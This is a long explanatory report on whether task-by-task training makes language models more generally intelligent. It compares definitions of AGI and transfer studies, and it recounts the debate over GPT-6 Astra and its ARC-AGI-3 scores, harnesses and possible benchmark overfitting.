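Variety in training seems to reduce the harm that training on one task does to others. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as a description of a wall's colour, to half of the practice attempts. Shopping practice had lowered the household score from 21.9 to 17.0 percent, but with the added details it raised the score to 25.8 percent. Presumably the model had to learn to pick out the relevant details and could rely less on the layout of one environment. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well for each domain as training on that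 domain alone, although the mixture contained six times as many examples in total.

Training on a mixture of tasks mainly protects the skills that the mixture includes. Liu and colleagues first trained a model on recorded attempts at shopping, household and laboratory tasks, but not Sokoban. This early training made the model's shopping and household skills more resistant to damage from later RL, but made its Sokoban skill less resistant. After practice on shopping tasks, the model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, while the score of a model without the early training stayed at about 12 or 13 percent.

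### From small models to the leading ones

Most of the controlled studies used models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, mostly Qwen models, so the results may overstate or understate transfer in the leading systems. A larger model has more knowledge for training to bring out, so its gains might transfer more. But it may also already check its work and follow every requirement, so practising those habits would help it less. Results from the small models show little sign of a trend with size. In Xi and colleagues' study, average far transfer was 3.3 points for the model with 3 billion weights and 3.4 for the one with 7 billion.

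Leading developers also train models on more kinds of task at once. A small study trains a model on one kind of task and tests it on another, while Moonshot ran RL on hundreds of kinds together. In such a mixture, many small amounts of transfer could add up, or the gains could overlap because the model learns the same few habits from every task. An experiment with five environments can't show which happens.

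Outsiders can hardly measure transfer in the leading models while the training data is secret. Even with Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, Mehta and colleagues could not rule out that the benchmarks had appeared in the pretraining data. Near transfer is probably stronger than far transfer in larger models too, since this pattern appeared across several models and kinds of task, but the exact sizes of the gains will probably differ.

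To measure how far training on other tasks improves a skill, a leading developer could retrain its model without tasks that teach that skill, remove the related text from every stage of training, and test how much of the skill remained. Moonshot did part of this for hacking. Repeating it for law, medicine and spreadsheets would take a separate training run for each, and competitors would learn from the results which data was worth buying.

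## What counts as general intelligence

Evidence of transfer supports the generality claim only if the improvements are steps toward general intelligence. People mean at least four things by that phrase, and a skill gained through targeted training counts as progress under some definitions but not others.

A thought experiment makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 tasks, including every paid task and every exam anyone can think of. The developer trains a system on each one separately, with separate data, experts and graders, until it does each task better than the professionals. Practice at one task never helps with another. A collector then asks the system to catalogue 500 seashells under a scheme the collector made up last week. The system fails because this task isn't on the list. All of its skill comes from training on specific tasks, whereas the skills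 of real language models share weights and pretraining.

### Breadth of performance

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apart from the condition about autonomy, this amounts to counting tasks. If task i earns a share wᵢ of all wages, a system's breadth is

B = the sum of wᵢ over the tasks it does better than people

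On the natural reading of "most", the system counts as generally intelligent once B exceeds one half. Suppose 0.01 percent of all wages are paid for building financial models. Training a system to outperform bankers at this task then adds 0.01 percentage points to B, whether the system needed 5,000 practice spreadsheets or one. The claim that targeted training makes a system more general is therefore almost automatically true, though each round of training may add very little.

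The list-trained system meets this part of the definition if people earn more than half of all wages doing its 10,000 tasks. Its failure with the seashells hardly matters. This test makes sense for someone who mainly wants to know when AI could replace most workers, though it sounds odd as a way to judge intelligence.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more detailed version in 2023, called "Levels of AGI". It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone (summarized in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only at Go. Systems from around 2024 reached only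 the lowest AGI level, "Emerging".

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. If a system can only be narrow or general, most skills added by targeted training leave its classification unchanged, and one suddenly makes it general. With degrees, a developer can make gradual progress, but another spreadsheet skill counts for less than a skill of a new kind.

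A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows that the framework's general category also includes learning new skills, which the list-trained system can't do. Whether this disqualifies the system depends on whether the requirement to perform well on "most" tasks allows it to skip the ones that involve learning.

### A profile of human abilities

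Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

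| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding to a short list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
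| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Training a language model to build financial models of buyouts would not raise its score under this definition, which deliberately excludes specialized know-how with economic value. Training counts only if it improves one of the ten abilities, and only up to the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so later progress on the research-level problems in FrontierMath would not add to its total. A few kinds of targeted training therefore make a model more generally intelligent in this sense, but most do not.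 A developer who wanted a higher total would do better to work on memory, where GPT-5 scored zero.

Long context windows can hide this weakness. If a company gives a model the record of all its earlier work at the start of each session, the model will seem to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

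Developers could also train systems specifically for the ten tests. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to train on similar questions, and recommend rephrasing the questions or using different ones. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that their definition requires coverage of many abilities but not transfer to new conditions. If the developer's list included the tests, the list-trained system could score nearly full points on eight of the abilities. It should do badly at storing new memories and at on-the-spot reasoning, which is supposed to involve problems that learned habits can't solve. Its total would be about 80 out of 100, or more if practice at the format of reasoning tests helped.

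It isn't clear that 80 points would put the system close to general intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90 percent on speed gets 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. The choice of average can change the total greatly. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, so the zero for memory would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to 0.

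### Efficiency in acquiring skills

The seashell task matters most under the definition François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can give a system any level of skill at a task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning, but a chess program's skill may show only that its programmers were good at learning.

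Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, the core of the formula is

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities are measured against the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of the information in that program that the learner had before training. Experience is the relevant new information the learner received during training, measured on the same scale, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program's information found in neither the learner's starting knowledge nor the simplest solution that works perfectly in training. If that simplest solution also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, because the learner did not have to handle anything new.

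The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

GD, P and E stand for generalization difficulty, prior knowledge and experience. The task's value is ω, and the skill level it requires is θ. The sum includes only the possible courses of training, C, that bring the learner to that level, each weighted by its probability, p(C). A learner that reaches the level half the time therefore receives only about half the credit.

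In this invented example, two learners reach the same skill on the same two tasks. For simplicity, ω and θ are both 1, and each learner has one possible course of training.

| Learner and task | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, tax form | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.50 |
| Quick learner, seashells | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Heavily trained learner, tax form | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
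| Heavily trained learner, seashells | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The quick learner averages 1.25 and the heavily trained one averages 0.08. A customer who needs to fill in a tax form would find them equally useful. But the heavily trained learner had already seen nearly everything in the test, so it had little left to work out.

Under this definition, a skill gained through targeted training is almost no evidence of intelligence. More training increases the fraction's denominator and usually reduces its numerator. The system trained on the list scores near zero on each of its 10,000 tasks, however well it does them, and zero on the seashells. If the developer trained it on seashells too, that would add one more score near zero.

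The generality claim could still be true under Chollet's definition, depending on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the whole training process, each round of targeted training is just more experience. But the learner could also be the finished model, picking up a new task from instructions and a few examples. All its earlier training is then prior knowledge, and only the part relevant to the new task counts against it. If practising 10,000 tasks had taught a model how to learn, it would need less experience with a new task, and its score would rise. Chollet doesn't want to count knowledge of how to learn against the model, because he considers it part of intelligence. So a defender of the generality claim would need to show that targeted training makes models learn unfamiliar tasks faster, not just score better on the tasks they practised.

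Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Researchers have to approximate it with tests of unfamiliar puzzles, such as Chollet's ARC. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced surgeon may learn new procedures more slowly than a student, but most people wouldn't call the surgeon less intelligent for that reason. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

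### A common factor behind the scores

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in a statistical sense since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Gignac and another psychologist, Szodorai, had proposed defining AGI as the same pattern in the scores of AI systems.

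Under this definition, the pattern belongs to a group of systems, because a correlation requires several of them. A single model can only have a high or low score on the common factor. The pattern could also exist among systems that are all far below human level.

To find the factor, researchers look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share it captures is

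(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With five unrelated tests, this is 20 percent. With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, it is about 77 percent.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near copies and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, and models with more weights tended to score higher on it, though the gains shrank as models got larger. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the factor accounts for 66 percent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what the models have been taught.

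Krakauer did a similar analysis of 19 better-known models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The common factor captured 90 percent of the variation, partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still captured 77 percent, with an average correlation of 0.71, consistent with the formula above. The factor's share also fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 percent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, but with only seven models in each group, the evidence is weak.

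Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed newer benchmarks and found a main factor that captures about half the variation in scores and to which every benchmark contributes positively. A weaker second factor, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at operating software from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls this factor "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

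### Why scores could rise together without a common ability

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each of them, because customers want them all. The scores would be much the same in both worlds.

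An invented example shows why. Suppose three developers release models on the same day, and each spends equal amounts on three skills that have nothing to do with each other:

| Spending per skill | Coding | Law | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| $20 million | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| $30 million | 60 | 70 | 50 |

If models released on the same day differ only in their developers' budgets, every pair of skills can have a correlation of 1, and one factor can explain all the variation, even if money spent on coding does not improve performance in law. That factor is the size of the developer's budget, and removing the trend over time would not eliminate it. The 77 percent that Krakauer found after removing that trend could therefore reflect differences in budgets as well as a shared ability.

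If several developers with different budgets built list-trained systems, their scores would also show a strong common factor. All the systems would fail the seashell test, so its scores would not correlate with any others. If a developer paid to train just one skill, the common factor would weaken slightly, because one score would rise without the others. So scores that rise together do not by themselves support the generality claim.

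Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for also follow the main factor. But it is hard to know which benchmarks would be unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

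Transfer experiments are more direct, because they change the training for one skill and measure the effect on others. Most have found some far transfer, but much less than the gain from direct practice. This suggests a mixture of the two worlds, with targeted training closer to the contingent one. Pretraining may be closer to the deep one, which would fit Ilić and Gignac's finding that larger models score higher on the common factor.

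### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The lack of an agreed definition became a public problem in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

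Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. He had already announced AGI once that year, in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fortune (2026) reports that he then qualified the claim by saying the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable.

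Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied to the September post that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticizes Marcus. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI* but relied in this argument on a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester argues that several of these tasks describe something closer to superintelligence and that critics keep raising the standard.

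The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on artificial general intelligence, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. Brockman's omission is a little surprising, because in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that could be run.

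The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test, which measures whether a person can tell a machine's conversation from a human's. The comparison also includes the list Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, on which eight successes out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. Astra's published scores vary widely across areas including reasoning, software, science and office work. It solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Nobody had directly tested it on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed.

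The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems shouldn't be combined. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and that it then used Astra to formalize and check it, so the proof can't count as Astra's discovery even if it holds up. Outside experts still had to examine it when the AGI Society wrote.

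Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same scores. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general though not very good. The AI researcher Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, which is in effect Chollet's standard. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, finds that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark, which none of the four definitions measures directly.

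Forrester's "barely competent" is a reasonable description if AGI means breadth of ability, though it is hard to convert benchmark scores into percentiles of skilled adults. If AGI means efficient learning, high scores in office work and mathematics can't establish it, because OpenAI could have produced them through targeted training. The most relevant result is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar games, but the organization that runs the test cautions that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

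## ARC-AGI, a test designed so that skill cannot be bought

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning and published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that were meant to be impossible to practise for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since released two harder versions. The results bear directly on the generality claim, because its defenders need to show that training on known tasks makes models better at learning unknown ones.

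### The original puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets the first grid of a new pair and has two attempts at drawing the second.

Suppose the first grid in each pair contains several green rectangles, one of which has a magenta cell inside. In the second grid, that whole rectangle is magenta. Most people would see the rule almost at once. But if the marked rectangle is also the largest in the first two pairs, only the third pair, where it isn't, shows whether the magenta cell or the size determines which rectangle changes.

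People wrote the puzzles by hand and gave each one a different rule, so memorizing old solutions shouldn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or of small whole numbers, which children normally have before the age of four. Official scores come from hidden puzzles. One hidden set is "semi-private" because ARC Prize has to send it to companies' servers to test their models, so it could leak. Another, used for contests, is fully private. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of version 1.

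### How programs learned to solve them

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. General scaling of language models raised scores only from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for the far more capable GPT-4o in 2024.

The best contest entry of 2024 scored 53.5 percent with test-time training, which changes a model's weights during the test. For each new puzzle, a program trains the model on the example pairs before it answers, often adding copies with rotated grids or swapped colours. This is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the model learns something about each puzzle while taking the test.

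In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent within ARC Prize's computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. In his announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. This was not cheating, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to teach solvers the format and the core knowledge, but it gave o3 practice that the human solvers had not had.

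Version 2 came out in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with 24 percent. It trained a model with 4 billion weights on many synthetic puzzles beforehand, then on each new puzzle during the test. Developers could also raise scores by using more computing. The company Poetiq built a harness that has a model repeatedly improve its own answers, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98.5 percent on version 1 and 95.0 percent on version 2, according to OpenAI.

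Some of this skill can be learned without practice beforehand. For each puzzle, CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 weights, starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20 percent of the version 1 evaluation puzzles, though its designers had built some useful assumptions into the network.

### Overfitting to a kind of puzzle

A hidden test set prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't prevent a developer from paying to train it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could do this. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with software, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised, leaving the model little to work out.

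Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened to versions 1 and 2. Their main evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the same colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

This is convincing evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but weaker evidence that Google trained the model to do well on the test. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages about them. Chollet and colleagues accept that the exposure may have been accidental and that they can't measure how much it raised the scores.

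### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released version 3, which replaced the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover which keys move the character, what the guards do and what counts as winning, then combine these discoveries on later levels. Nine of the 13 people who tried it finished all nine levels.

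The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The non-public games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did in the earlier versions. Most researchers can use only the public games. *Schema* (2026), which studies agents that write programs to understand unfamiliar environments, tested them on all 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because developers can tailor a system to those games.

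### How the scoring works

Version 3 scores a player on how few actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level's score is

(h / a)²

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. The score on a single level can slightly exceed 100 percent, but a cap keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the average. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, at which point finishing the level would score at most 4 percent.

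ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for frontier AI. The two scores measure different things. The human score means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. Individual players did much less well, finishing the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, according to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 percent.

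The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but switched to the median because a lucky guess early in a level could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match.

### From below 1 percent to 99.9 percent

The models of spring 2026 did very badly even compared with the average tester. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official list with 0.50 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent. Their successors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's explanation, which the blogger ddxgz summarizes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, is that the models sometimes noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one from their training data.

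By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model sees the game and can write notes, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses two features of OpenAI's service. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes the earlier part of a session when the session gets too long.

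These features matter because the games produce so much text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens. One of Astra's runs had passed 200 screens by the eighth level. Once the oldest messages are gone, a model has to rely on its notes for anything it learned early in the game.

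| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and the most reasoning. The adapter also made it cost less at every setting, since it didn't have to work out the game again after each move. Oddly, in the standard harness Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

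The 99.9 percent run cost about $342 per game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they finished 42 percent of their attempts, as on the public games, each finished game cost about $35, or about a tenth of what Astra cost per game. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in the number of actions it took, but it cost more.

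### Whether the harness deserves the credit

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent. With the two OpenAI features turned on, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the games where Astra scored 99.9 percent. Astra therefore needed good memory for its top score, but Sol did much worse with the same help.

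Developers can also build skill at particular games into a harness. Researchers at Duke University designed one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. The researchers had apparently put their own understanding of some games into the software. OpenAI's settings don't seem to be tailored to particular games in this way, since customers use them for ordinary work and the settings helped on nearly all the hidden games.

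Chollet accepts this distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The adapter seems closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. Even the 62.7 percent is probably above the average person's score, if OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent on the easier games is about right.

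### Whether Astra had practised

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether Astra trained on similar games. A footnote says the two settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this refers to the harness, not the training data.

There are some reasons to suspect that it did. Chollet thinks companies prepared their models for the earlier versions, and in February he predicted that scores on version 3 would rise quickly if large developers began "directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". Anyone can study the 25 public games and have a model write thousands more. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but can't inspect a company's training data. Earlier OpenAI models had also played the semi-private games through OpenAI's servers. The company could have recorded the games, though there is no evidence that it trained on them.

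Other evidence suggests that Astra can learn new rules as it plays. In the game s5i5, the player uses controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate mechanisms. Astra invented a shorthand for their lengths and positions and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. It could not have done this by recalling a list of moves. It may have learned to take such notes by practising other games, but it still had to work out what to put in them.

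Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, according to remarks quoted by commenters in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex. When ARC Prize released version 3, he had guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took about six months. In the quoted remarks, he didn't say whether he thought OpenAI had targeted the test.

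If Astra had little or no practice at such games, its score is the best evidence so far that training can make a model better at learning unfamiliar tasks, though the improvement might come from pretraining rather than targeted training. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, the result mostly supports the claim that targeted training can fix weaknesses, since one that looked fundamental in March was gone by September. OpenAI could check how much practice mattered by removing games from Astra's training and testing it again, much as Moonshot did with hacking.

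### What action efficiency leaves out

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking and using tools don't count. A model could therefore consider thousands of moves, make the best one and add only one action to its total. Counting this way is reasonable if the purpose is to measure how much a player learns from each observation. Someone who tries every key at random learns little per move and gets a low score. But a model can use more computation to take fewer actions, so a low action count doesn't mean that the game was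 easy for it.

The measure also leaves out everything the player did before the game. A model that had practised a million similar games and one that had practised none would get the same score if they took the same number of moves. Under Chollet's definition, which also counts relevant experience from training, the first would rate much lower.

Leaving out past experience would do no harm if the games were so unfamiliar that earlier practice couldn't help. ARC Prize tried to make them that unfamiliar, but can't be sure it succeeded without knowing what Astra trained on. The human testers had experience too, and some had presumably played many video games, but none could have played millions of games designed to resemble this test.

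### Progress, but not proof

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had warned that mastering the games would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and few possible moves, whereas problems outside games are often open-ended. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the result impressive and is pleased that Astra builds explicit models of the games, but wants to know how robust this ability is elsewhere.

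On October 28, EconoTimes still reported the same two scores. It added that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional work.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Such tests would be very different from the earlier ones, which used tasks that untrained people could do in minutes. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, if ARC Prize can no longer find such tasks, that would be stronger evidence of AGI than Astra's score on this test.

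## Whether the need for task-by-task training shows that general intelligence is missing

Developers pay bankers for thousands of practice spreadsheets, which they would have little reason to do if language models picked up new tasks as easily as people do. In his letter, Ng drew a cautious conclusion from this kind of work. Others have gone further and concluded that current models lack something essential to general intelligence. They could be right even if every targeted repair succeeded, so their argument challenges the claim that the models have general intelligence, not the claim that their weaknesses can be fixed.

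### The argument and its authors

In an August 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared today's training data to the expert systems of the 1980s. To build an expert system, programmers questioned specialists and wrote down their knowledge as explicit rules. Developers now pay specialists for examples of their reasoning and train a model to imitate those examples. Millidge took the amount of effort this requires as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess".

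Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered a different comparison in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025). He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

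The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, built on these ideas a week later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that there is no point in teaching models Excel in advance if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the recent progress in language models comes from data and practice that developers prepared for particular tasks (Millidge).
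2. People learn new tasks without this kind of preparation (Patel and Sutskever).
3. A system that needs the preparation therefore lacks a way of learning that general intelligence requires (all three).
4. Developers can't make up for this by preparing a model for every task, because there are too many tasks (Millidge and Patel).
5. So general intelligence will need a better way of learning, and more training of the present kind won't produce it soon.

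None of the three dismisses AI. Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. Millidge said the comparison had moved him only "slightly" toward later dates, and described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes".

### How much of the progress comes from data

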